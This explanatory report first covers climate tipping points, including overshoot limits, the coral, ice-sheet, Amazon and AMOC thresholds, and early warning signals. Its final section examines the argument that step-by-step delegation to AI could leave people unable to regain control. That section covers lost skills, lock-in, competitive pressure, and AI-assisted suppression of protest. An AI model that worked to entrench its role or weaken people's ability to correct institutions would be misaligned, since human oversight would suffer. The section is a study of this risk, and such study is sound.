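where R is the largest exceedance of the threshold, t is the time spent above it, and d describes how quickly the system responds near the fold. Because the time is squared, halving it allows about four times the exceedance. For the first equation d is about 6.9. An exceedance of 0.0025 is then safe for about 30 units of time, and one of 0.01 for about 15. (In one such unit, a small disturbance at x = −1 shrinks to about a seventh of its size.)

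The square arises because the system moves slowly near the fold. A larger exceedance pushes the system through this region faster, but the time needed is inversely proportional only to the square root of the exceedance. Quadrupling the exceedance therefore halves the time available to reverse the warming.

Ritchie and his co-authors tested the formula on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the forcing is the share of sunlight that the region reflects. The share is about 0.47 today, and the monsoon shuts down if it stays above about 0.53. In their examples, the monsoon recovered after the share briefly exceeded this threshold by 0.01 or 0.02, but not after the share exceeded it by 0.03 for slightly longer.

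Ritchie and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the AMOC, using Cessi's equation and an assumed threshold of 4 °C. In one scenario, warming peaks at 5 °C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The flow falls from 9 sverdrups to 2 and never recovers. In the other, warming peaks at 6 °C but settles within 1,150 years, and the flow weakens sharply, then recovers. The higher peak does less lasting damage because it is over sooner. Even then, the AMOC begins to recover only after warming has fallen some way below 4 °C, so returning to the threshold would not have been enough.

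### Slow ice and faster currents

The same paper also expresses the limit in terms of τ, the time a system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the level where warming finally settles. The system is safe if the exceedance, divided by the distance between the threshold and that final level, is less than 16τ²/t², where t is the time spent above the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 2 °C and warming peaks at 2.5 °C before settling at 1.5 °C, the ratio is 1, so the time above the threshold must be less than 4τ. The limit is therefore 40 years for a system that recovers in 10 years, and 4,000 years for one that recovers in 1,000.

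*The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) lists how long various systems would take to tip. Its central estimate is 10,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet (range 1,000 to 15,000) and 50 years for the AMOC (range 15 to 300). If recovery times differ by the same ratio, Greenland could exceed its warming threshold by the same relative amount for about 200 times as long as the AMOC without tipping. The AMOC figure is disputed, since the 2021 paper counted the AMOC among the slow systems, with a transition lasting centuries.

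The Greenland ice sheet has one of the lowest thresholds in the review, at about 1.5 °C of warming, but it changes so slowly that there is a lot of time to reverse the warming before it tips. In the simple model used in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025), the ice sheet tipped only if warming stayed above 1.5 °C for more than 10,000 years. The fastest systems, such as coral reefs, avoided tipping only if warming exceeded their thresholds by a small amount and for no more than a few decades. Even an ice sheet that doesn't tip still loses ice and raises sea level while the climate is too warm for it.

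The overshoot calculations look much more reassuring for the AMOC than the Utrecht simulations do. They use a fixed threshold of 4 °C, so warming that peaks at 3 °C does not exceed it. In the Utrecht model, with its correction for fresh water, rapid warming started a collapse at 2 °C. Rapid cooling after a peak shortens the time above the threshold, but rapid warming beforehand may tip the system at a temperature it could have withstood under slower warming.

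### Where the simple model stops working

The inverse-square relation requires that the fold stay fixed and that the forcing rise and fall symmetrically and change slowly compared with the system. Symmetry matters least, since the 2021 paper also found good agreement for less regular warming paths. But most of its models have a single variable and a single timescale, while in a real ocean, currents adjust within years and deep water takes centuries.

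Random fluctuations also weaken the guarantee, because with them Ritchie and colleagues could give only a probability of tipping. That probability is above zero even if the forcing peaks just short of the threshold, and it approaches 1 if the forcing changes very slowly relative to the strength of the fluctuations. Systems can also affect one another, as when meltwater from Greenland adds fresh water to the North Atlantic. The 2025 calculations leave out such links, although some of the thresholds they use may partly include them.

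A fold may also move as the climate changes. The Utrecht team showed this with a five-box model of the Atlantic. When the supply of fresh water did not depend on temperature, 5 °C of warming destroyed the strong circulation at any pace. When warming reduced the supply, as it had in the team's full climate model, the circulation survived 5 °C of warming at 0.01 °C a year but collapsed when the same warming came at 0.05 °C a year.

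The border between recovery and collapse is a single number in the first equation, but in a full ocean model it is a surface in a space with a dimension for every temperature, salinity and current in the model. Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, located one state on this surface in a global ocean model. They averaged an ocean state that was heading for recovery with one that was heading for collapse, then ran the model to see whether the average recovered or collapsed. By repeating this whenever the recovering and collapsing simulations diverged, they followed the border for more than a thousand simulated years, until the ocean settled into an unstable state with a flow of about 3.2 sverdrups. The model's two stable states have flows of about 21 and 0 sverdrups.

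The current's strength was a poor predictor of whether it would recover or collapse. An early pair of simulations began at 7.6 and 7.2 sverdrups, and both fell below 4 within five years, but one eventually recovered and the other collapsed. The North Atlantic holds less heat in the unstable state than in either stable state, so the unstable state is not a halfway point between them. A better predictor was whether the surface of the northern Atlantic was becoming lighter or denser overall, because the effects making it lighter and denser nearly cancelled at the border between recovery and collapse. The simulations held the atmosphere and sea ice fixed, so they leave out the weather that could push a real ocean across that border.

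In some comprehensive climate models, today's AMOC has only one stable state, so a collapsed circulation would eventually recover once the disturbance ended. The model used in the Utrecht study is one of these unless researchers add fresh water. Dijkstra (2026), in *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that the real AMOC has more than one stable state. Simple models have supported this conclusion for decades, but comprehensive ones have produced collapsed states only recently.

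## Which climate thresholds are established, and can they be located in advance?

Scientists usually give a tipping threshold as a range of global warming, and some ranges are very wide. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, estimated that the AMOC would collapse at about 4 °C, with a range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C. Warming has just reached the bottom of that range, at about 1.4 °C.

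The team reviewed more than 220 papers and listed 16 parts of the climate in which change becomes self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming. The first major assessment, in 2008, listed nine. The team dropped Arctic summer sea ice because newer research had found no threshold beyond which its loss sustains itself. Armstrong McKay (2022), in an explainer with the same title, calls tipping "possible" once warming passes the lowest estimate of a system's threshold and "likely" once it passes the central estimate.

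*Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) updated the evidence for the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, the assessment by 160 authors. The table compares the two sets of estimates, with ranges in brackets.

| System | Threshold, 2022 | Threshold, 2025 | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.0) | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | About a decade |
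| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | Around 1.5 °C (0.8–3.4) | 1,000 to 15,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | Around 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | Hundreds to thousands of years |
| AMOC | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | Around 2 °C | 15 to 300 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | Lowest estimate now 1.5 °C | About a century |

### Warm-water corals

Corals get most of their food from microscopic algae that live in their tissue. During a marine heatwave, corals lose these algae, a process called bleaching, and they starve if the algae stay away too long. According to *Can Bacterial Manipulation Deliver Reef-Scale Thermal Enhancement of Corals?*, almost 80% of the world's reefs bleached between 2023 and 2025.

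The feedback that makes coral loss self-perpetuating comes from what grows afterwards, not from heat alone. Living corals build the complex structure on which young corals settle, while seaweed that overruns a dead reef hinders their return. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes coral-dominated and algae-dominated reefs as alternative stable states.

The 2025 assessment found that warming had passed 1.2 °C, the central estimate of the corals' threshold, but it had already done so by 2023, when the first edition came out. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) explain why the coral authors waited two years to say that reefs were reaching their tipping point. By then, warming in 2024 had exceeded 1.5 °C (the top of their range), the worst bleaching on record was under way, and the coral authors expected long-term warming to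 reach 1.5 °C within a decade. McField and colleagues add that functional reefs will survive at a meaningful scale only if warming settles below 1.2 °C after as small an overshoot as possible.

Warming beyond the central estimate for a threshold does not establish that the threshold itself has been passed. If the true threshold for reefs could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 °C, it might still be slightly above today's temperature. The central estimate has also changed since 2022, when it was 1.5 °C, a level that warming has not yet passed.

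*Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable* (Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen, 2026) rejects the claim, calling the status of coral tipping points uncertain. It argues that overstated confidence damages trust in scientists and makes conservation less likely. Its main objection is to how researchers estimate coral deaths from heat. The usual measure is the degree heating week, which multiplies the length of a heatwave by how far it exceeds the historical average of the year's warmest month. If that average is 28 °C, four weeks at 29 °C make four degree heating weeks. In climate models, reefs experience at least eight of these almost every year by 2100, even if warming stops at 2 °C.

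This calculation holds the 28 °C benchmark fixed and so assumes that corals cannot adapt, as Vogt-Vincent (2026) points out in a comment for Oxford University, also titled *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*. If their tolerance rose by half a degree, the heatwave in the example would drop from four degree heating weeks to two. Corals already survive heat that killed many corals half a century ago. In ecological models that include evolution, reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stays within 2 °C.

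The disagreement is therefore largely about whether corals can evolve as fast as the water warms. *Can Bacterial Manipulation Deliver Reef-Scale Thermal Enhancement of Corals?* describes corals as already adapting, but at a natural pace that is likely too slow. Vogt-Vincent concedes that the outlook is worse in the Atlantic than in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, and that reefs will largely stop building new rock even where corals persist. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a surviving reef, since one side could count a community of hardy corals that no longer builds rock as a recovery and the other as a loss. Both sides expect severe decline under current policies.

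### The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets

Evidence of past collapse is one of the main reasons to think Greenland's ice sheet has a threshold. Part of it collapsed in a warm period between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the world was up to about 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Much more of it may have disappeared in an earlier period, about 400,000 years ago, which was perhaps half a degree warmer still and lasted longer. Such large losses under slightly warmer conditions are hard to explain without a feedback like the one between melting and the ice sheet's falling height. These periods are imperfect matches for today because the Earth's orbit and the regional pattern of warmth were different.

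A simulation has widened the range for Greenland's threshold, raising its upper end from 3.0 to 3.4 °C of warming. In the simulation, the ice sheet melted almost completely only at 3.2 to 3.4 °C, possibly because the terrain in the central west helps hold the ice in place.

There is better agreement that the loss would last. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite a model study in which, once the southern part of the ice sheet has lost more than the equivalent of 0.4 metres of sea level, full regrowth takes tens of thousands of years and needs greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels. The whole ice sheet holds the equivalent of about 7 metres, so in this model losing about 6% of the ice is irreversible on any human timescale.

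The West Antarctic ice sheet has a different feedback. Most of the ice rests on rock far below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes down towards the interior. Warm seawater melts the ice at the grounding line, where the ice sheet lifts off the rock and begins to float. As the line retreats inland, it reaches deeper rock and thicker ice. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, which makes the line retreat further. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. The retreat stops only where the ice reaches a stable position, often on higher rock.

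A collapse would raise sea level by 3 to 5 metres, mostly over centuries to millennia, although the highest projection from one set of 16 ice models reaches 4.4 metres by 2300 under high emissions. Some researchers have proposed a faster mechanism, in which tall ice cliffs crumble under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The case for a threshold does not depend on this mechanism, which nobody has observed in Antarctica. A study with three ice sheet models found the region less vulnerable to it than earlier work had suggested.

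Researchers cannot tell whether West Antarctica has already crossed its threshold. One modelling study suggests that the ice along the Amundsen Sea may have done so, while another finds that it has not. Armstrong McKay and colleagues suspect that even the lowest estimate, 1 °C, is too high to be safe in the long run, and suggest a precautionary limit of 0.5 °C, which the world passed decades ago. Regrowing the ice would probably take a colder climate than keeping it, since seabed sediments show that West Antarctica stayed free of ice when the continent's ice sheet first formed about 34 million years ago.

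### The Amazon rainforest

Amazon trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air. Wind carries the moisture further inland, where it falls as rain again. When drought or logging removes trees, the forest downwind gets less rain and loses trees too. A second feedback works over much smaller areas. Where the canopy thins, grass spreads and the air near the ground dries, so fires start more easily and thin the canopy further.

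The threshold for Amazon dieback depends on deforestation as well as temperature. In modelling that Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite, regional dieback begins at 3.7 to 4.0 °C without further deforestation, but at 1.5 to 1.9 °C if deforestation reaches 22 to 28%. This interaction is the main reason they lowered their minimum estimate from 2 °C to 1.5 °C. A single temperature for the Amazon therefore means little without an assumption about land use. Governments in the region can also move the threshold by changing how much forest is cleared, which no government can do for an ice sheet.

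Climate models disagree about where the forest would die back and at what level of warming. Of twelve models run to the year 2300, nine showed dieback somewhere in the forest, at warming levels between 1.5 and 10.2 °C. Rainfall responded less to deforestation in a finer model that simulates individual storms than in coarser ones. This would weaken the feedback between forest and rain, but the simulation was short. A 2024 synthesis estimated that between 10 and 47% of the forest could face combined stresses beyond critical thresholds by 2050.

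Armstrong McKay and colleagues now have high confidence that dieback would be irreversible over decades to centuries. They are less sure how far it would spread.

### The AMOC under identical emissions

The North Atlantic overturning circulation carries about one petawatt of heat, roughly 50 times humanity's energy use, according to the magazine *Oceanography*. *Tipping points in ocean and atmosphere circulations* (Loriani, 2025) finds several lines of evidence that the circulation could collapse in a warmer climate with fresher seawater. The mechanism is the salt-advection feedback, but estimates of the threshold are less settled than for any other system in the table.

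The summary of the University of Exeter report lists the AMOC among systems that "likely have a tipping point around 2.0°C", half the central estimate from 2022. But it also says that the likelihood of tipping is uncertain because models and observations are limited, so the lower figure doesn't show that the threshold has been measured more precisely.

Thresholds are hard to locate partly because a model can show the AMOC either collapsing or recovering under the same emissions. In *The role of internal variability and feedbacks controlling AMOC stability*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023) ran a NASA climate model ten times under one intermediate emissions scenario. The runs differed only in their starting conditions, and the researchers added no extra fresh water, but the results still fell into two groups. Chance differences in how sea ice drifted and melted in the far North Atlantic,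 amplified by local feedbacks, helped determine the outcome of each run.

A second model shows similar sensitivity. In *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate*, a large set of simulations with the same high emissions produced very different sea temperatures in the northern North Atlantic, and the spread between runs more than doubled by mid-century.

Cini, Zappa and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold itself in *Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing*. In three runs of a simplified climate model, they raised carbon dioxide from 354 to 954 ppm over 3,000 years, then lowered it at the same rate. Two runs began from the same state, apart from a tiny random change in air pressure, and the third from a state eight years earlier. The AMOC collapsed in all three, but at carbon dioxide levels between 550 and 700 ppm, a difference of more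 than 750 years at 0.2 ppm a year. The level at which it recovered varied by up to 300 ppm.

These runs had the same forcing but did not all collapse at about the same point, as they would have if the AMOC had a single threshold in warming or carbon dioxide. Noise-induced tipping probably explains the difference, but it doesn't give planners a usable threshold. They would need the probability of collapse at each level of warming, which three runs of one simplified model cannot provide. In the Utrecht simulations, the outcome also depended on the pace of warming.

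Cini and colleagues also found that reversal can depend on chance. In one of their runs, the AMOC recovered at a higher carbon dioxide level than the one at which it had collapsed, the opposite of ordinary hysteresis. The model omits the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, which might make recovery harder in reality.

### How researchers measure slower recovery

Even if nobody can calculate a threshold in advance, a system might still show signs of approaching it. As a system nears a fold, the feedback that returns it to equilibrium weakens, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + F, a small disturbance to the lower state halves in 0.35 units of time when F is 0, in 0.8 when F is 0.3, and in 3.7 when F is 0.38, just short of the threshold. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down, and most early warning signals are based on it.

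In a real system nobody can apply a disturbance and time the recovery, so researchers use the disturbances that weather supplies. Cini and colleagues took yearly values of the AMOC's strength within a window of 70 or 300 years and subtracted the straight-line trend. They then fitted this equation to what remained:

dx/dt = λx + η

Here x is the distance from the trend, η is the random push from the weather, and λ is the recovery rate. Suppose the current is 1 sverdrup below its trend and typically regains 0.2 sverdrups over the next year. Then λ is about −0.2 per year. If, a century later, it typically regains only 0.1 from the same shortfall, λ has risen to about −0.1 and recovery is half as fast. The researchers move the window forward through the record and check whether λ rises towards zero, the point at which the current no longer recovers.

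They also track the variance. Disturbances that fade slowly add up, so the record fluctuates more as the threshold approaches. But the fluctuations also grow if the weather becomes more variable. λ is the better guide because it depends less on changes in the timing of weather fluctuations.

The signals had some success in the three simulations, but they also gave false positives, in which recovery slowed although no collapse was near. The researchers could check the signals because they knew when each simulated collapse had happened. Scientists have measured the real ocean current directly for only about 20 years, less than a third of the shorter window, so they rely on indirect evidence, mainly sea surface temperatures since the 19th century.

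A 2023 study in the journal *Nature Communications* used such temperatures to estimate that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century. Pearls and Irritations' *Study warns climate-driven collapse of critical ocean current system* quotes the study's acknowledgement that a full collapse before 2100 is unlikely according to IPCC assessments. An estimate like this assumes that the temperatures accurately represent the current and that the current will keep moving towards a fold as it has so far.

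The method also works only for some kinds of tipping. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, note that warning signs may be detectable if the forcing changes slowly enough and the system behaves in a regular way. Coral reefs do not meet these conditions, because single heatwaves, storms and disease outbreaks cause most of their sudden shifts. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* finds that the usual indicators perform weakly for reefs. In the Amazon, early satellite studies found slower recovery across much of the forest, but later results were patchier or less clear.

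### What 61 AMOC experts agreed on

In June 2026, 61 specialists from 11 countries met to discuss whether the AMOC can collapse, whether it has before and whether it will. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams et al., 2026) reports on the meeting, drawing on recordings and a participant survey.

The participants broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but not on how fast. They also agreed that the direct record is too short to separate human influence from natural swings. Some of the older evidence for tipping is now weaker. Researchers had long thought that the AMOC collapsed completely in certain cold periods near the end of the last ice age. The participants now consider this less certain, although the circulation almost certainly changed.

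The most contentious question was whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. Eight months earlier, Pep Canadell, director of the Global Carbon Project, had listed its slowdown among changes for which there is "clear evidence", in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025). Much of the dispute concerns a patch of the North Atlantic south of Greenland that has warmed less than the seas around it. Some researchers take this as evidence of a weakening current, but others think winds, clouds and air pollution could also have produced it.

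The participants also disagreed about whether the AMOC would tip under realistic warming. Most found it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but a second state matters little if no likely human action would push the ocean into it. The organisers recommend that modellers look for tipping by raising carbon dioxide, because the traditional method of adding fresh water to the model's North Atlantic often uses unrealistic amounts, and because warming can weaken the current in a different way, by reducing the heat the ocean releases to the air.

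The participants judged early warning signals "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", because the statistics provide too little information without an understanding of the physics and because false positives are a serious concern.

### A study of 27 models

Boers (2026), published in *PLOS Climate* in October, makes the signals harder to dismiss. Earlier work had found slower recovery in observed sea surface temperatures south of Greenland. Boers looked for the same sign in simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 climate models. None showed it in those temperatures, and most did not show it in the strength of the current either.

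Boers concludes that the AMOC in these models is not losing stability. If something other than the AMOC, such as a change in the weather, had slowed the observed recovery of sea temperatures, models that include that process should also show the slowing. None does, so Boers infers that the observed slowing probably comes from the real AMOC, which may be losing stability.

The inference depends on how well the models simulate other influences on the North Atlantic. The workshop participants could not rule out clouds and air pollution, among other influences, and models might simulate both badly. Temperature records from the 19th century are also much sparser than modern ones, and a change in coverage can alter a record's statistics even if the sea does not change.

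Another result in the study supports the workshop's caution. In a few individual simulations, the current recovered more slowly even though the models as a whole were not losing stability. Researchers can recognise such a case as chance by running the model again, but they cannot rerun the real ocean.

If Boers is right, climate models may understate the risk of a collapse, which fits the IPCC's view that these models tend to make the AMOC too stable. But even if the AMOC is losing stability, researchers could not infer from that how much more warming would cause it to collapse.

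### How firm the evidence is for each system

Armstrong McKay and colleagues rate their confidence that a system can tip at all under plausible future conditions. The rating does not cover whether it will tip, or at what temperature. High confidence requires several independent lines of evidence that agree, including strong parallels in past climates and consistent tipping in both simple and complex models. Medium confidence requires only that some models show tipping and that there are hints of it in past climates.

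The high rating for both ice sheets looks well founded. Their feedbacks follow from the shape of the ice and the rock beneath it, both sheets have probably shrunk drastically in past warm periods, and regrowth would take a very long time. The remaining doubt is about the threshold temperature. Greenland's range is 2.6 °C wide and includes both today's warming and the warming that current policies would bring.

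Corals also have a high rating, but the rating applies to tipping on single reefs and in regional clusters. There is good evidence that reefs can flip to algae and stay that way. It is much less certain that reefs worldwide are now passing a common point of no return, because that depends on how quickly corals adapt.

For the Amazon, confidence is high for small areas, medium for regions and low for the whole forest. This order is consistent with the two feedbacks, since the effect of fire on a patch of forest is easier to observe than the effect of tree loss on rainfall a thousand kilometres away.

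The AMOC is rated medium, though the workshop suggests that specialists are more divided than this rating implies. The feedback is well understood and the AMOC collapses in a growing number of models, but there is no agreed threshold, no secure evidence of a complete collapse in the past and no reliable warning signal.

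## How could step-by-step delegation to AI leave people unable to take control back?

Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they need people to run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence, and that people would then lose much of their power to correct what institutions do. People could lose control gradually in this way even if no AI system rebelled.

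### Why institutions need people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but they also influence institutions by being needed. A government that relies on workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them healthy, educated and at least somewhat cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting does, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

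In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI could do nearly all mental work as well as people can, workers would have few tasks left to move to, and income would go mainly to whoever owned or ran the AI.

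Governments also depend on the people in their police forces and armies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator needs guards who stay loyal. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check.

Culture depends on people's attention. A belief spreads only if people take it up, and one that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, and also made up a growing part of the audience, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

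### The example of oil states

In what political scientists call rentier states, the government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. They contrast this with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated population, invested in schools, and gave way to democracy about two generations later.

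The oil example supports a weaker claim than the one about AI. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, so they show what happens when a state depends less on its people in one way, not in every way. Norway also gets part of its income from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the money arrived. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the argument but gives less weight to taxes, holding that ordinary people's leverage comes mainly from their ability to stop working or rebel.

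### How losses spread

If people lost their economic power, they might still use the state to protect themselves, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues see two problems with this. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. State support also makes people dependent on the state. A household that goes from paying taxes to living on government payments loses its financial leverage over the state and becomes subject to financial pressure from it.

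Culture raises the same difficulty. A government could regulate manipulative AI content to protect people, but this would give it more power over what they read and believe. People can use one domain to defend the others only while they still have influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and rapid growth could hide the change. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get basic goods, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

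Neither outcome is permanent by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and a lasting lack of any realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence in much more detail than how they could lose the means to regain it. Several separate obstacles could keep people from reversing course, and some are more serious than others.

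### Lost skills

When AI has done a job for long enough, the people who used to do it retire and nobody replaces them. The number of people with the skill can start to fall even before AI is good enough to do the job. Medical students who expect software to read X-rays may choose another speciality, which leaves hospitals short of radiologists and gives them more reason to buy the software. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

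*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the idea to government, in a scenario set around 2049. Each decision made without officials leaves them less practised at making the next one. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and standing to contest AI systems' decisions. The paper concludes that this makes disempowerment irreversible.

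Losing skills would not by itself make delegation irreversible, because people can relearn them from books, recordings and practice, and AI systems could teach them. Reversal would still be slow and expensive. The delay could be serious, since training a specialist doctor takes more than ten years and a crisis might leave only weeks. Losing judgement is worse than losing a craft, because officials who can no longer tell whether a system is deciding badly may see no reason to start retraining.

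### Systems that no longer run without AI

Even skilled people might be unable to take over if the work has changed to suit machines. Kulveit and colleagues mention financial markets that move too fast for human traders, and laws so complex that nobody can apply them without AI. A tax office's software, for example, might set a separate rate for every business and adjust it hourly. To replace the software, the government would have to rehire its former clerks and also write a tax law that they could apply.

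Switching off one system can also disrupt others. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives the example of a highly optimised supply chain in which a minor disruption could set off a cascade of failures. If ports, banks and warehouses all relied on fast replies from each other's AI systems, shutting down one system might be such a disruption.

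This could block a sudden shutdown, at least where shutting down would cause deaths. It is much less of an obstacle to a gradual shutdown, in which people keep the AI running while they build a replacement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses railway gauges to show how an early choice can become hard to undo. But railways in the United States did switch from more than twenty incompatible gauges to a single one. Redesigning a system around people mostly takes time and money. The cost grows with each system that institutions build around AI, and it could eventually reach the "extremely costly" level that the International AI Safety Report counts as loss of control.

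### Competitors who keep delegating

Companies and countries may want to take decisions back from AI but fear losing to rivals that keep delegating. The table shows the yearly profits, in millions of euros, of two shipping companies in a made-up example.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
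| **A delegates to AI** | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Companies A and B each earn more by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if they kept people in charge. A company that then puts people back in charge on its own drops from 8 to 3, but if both do it together, both earn 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

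Competition can stop one party from reversing course alone, but it doesn't stop the parties from agreeing to reverse together. Agreements need enforcement, however, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profit a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They also worry that a country that holds back alone might keep its government answerable to its citizens while the most powerful economies end up in the states where people have the least influence.

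In the shipping example, agreeing to go back is no harder than agreeing never to delegate would have been. Competition alone explains why delegation continues, but not why it would become harder to reverse. For that to happen, something else has to change too. For example, the governments that would enforce an agreement might come to depend on AI themselves, or one company might grow so dominant that it no longer gains from cooperating.

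The same pressure affects individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. In that first stage, an employee who stops using AI may lose their job to a colleague who still uses it.

AI developers describe their own position similarly. In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that investors would dismiss a chief executive who stopped releasing models while competitors continued. According to Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Only a few companies develop AI at the highest level. Limits on using AI would be much harder to agree on than limits on developing it, thezvi expects, and this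 seems right because millions of organisations would have to comply.

### People who benefit

Delegation also creates groups with a reason to defend it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI entrepreneurs and workers in AI companies, service firms and infrastructure whose livelihoods depend on further growth. People attached to an AI companion might also join them.

Opposition of this kind usually makes reversal harder without preventing it. The tobacco industry delayed restrictions on smoking for decades, but many governments eventually imposed them. Opposition blocks reversal only if the beneficiaries control the institutions everyone else would need to use, such as courts, elections and the police. In the most extreme version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, governments use AI to predict and suppress protest before it can have any effect. Even a majority that agreed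 on reversal and could afford it might then have no way to carry it out.

The argument that the loss of control would be permanent therefore depends heavily on political capture. The other obstacles strengthen the argument because a gradual withdrawal takes years, during which a government must keep skilled staff and sustain the policy through several elections, while foreign rivals may gain ground. A government could overcome any one of these difficulties and still give up when it faced them all.

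### Would law and ownership keep people in charge?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people would lose control in this way. According to thezvi, he argues that AI will be cheap and widespread, that many people will own it, and that rival systems will keep one another in check. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to unite against humans, and he asks when humans were ever in control.

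thezvi replies that the argument needs no alliance among AI systems. Owners who insist on approving every decision will lose to owners who let their AI act alone, so people could own all the AI and still direct very little of it. As for whether humans were ever in control, nobody has run society as a whole, but institutions that failed people badly enough have tended to break down because they needed people's cooperation. An institution that no longer needed cooperation could fail people and carry on.

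According to a blog post by RNWY, the economist Robin Hanson defends law differently, comparing future humans to retirees, who have few skills to offer and mainly need others to respect their property. If AI systems use the same property law to keep peace among themselves, they have a reason not to undermine it by robbing humans.

This argument gives more reason to expect that people will live comfortably than that they will keep control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital or state payments while losing influence. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when the economy is growing fast. The English landed aristocracy, for example, was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison with retirees is also weak in one respect, because retired people can vote and younger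 people protect pensions partly because they expect to need one. AI systems will not become human, so they would not have that reason to protect people's income.

### Could aligned AI restore control?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with the wishes of the people it works for would not be enough, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will also help it cut staff and lobby against regulation.

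Aligned AI could still lower some obstacles. It could retrain officials, simplify laws that have become unreadable, and help rivals find an agreement that each side can verify. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. thezvi considers it a reasonable fallback to build aligned AI first and then ask it how to prevent disempowerment.

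Thezvi's main worry about this plan is that people may take irreversible steps before they ask. One example is making very powerful models generally available, since nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. The plan would still need people with the authority to carry it out and enough expertise to check it. Aligned AI is therefore most useful when the obstacles are lost skills and complicated systems, and least useful when those in power do not want to give control back.

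### Does the argument assume that people will not resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed criticism. The scenarios of gradual loss by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain feedbacks that amplify the risk but none that dampen it. Society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. (A climate model that left out damping feedbacks would also exaggerate the danger.)

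People have fought back against disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters, went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier workers. America, Europe and China will also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes it less likely that the whole world will lose control at the same time.

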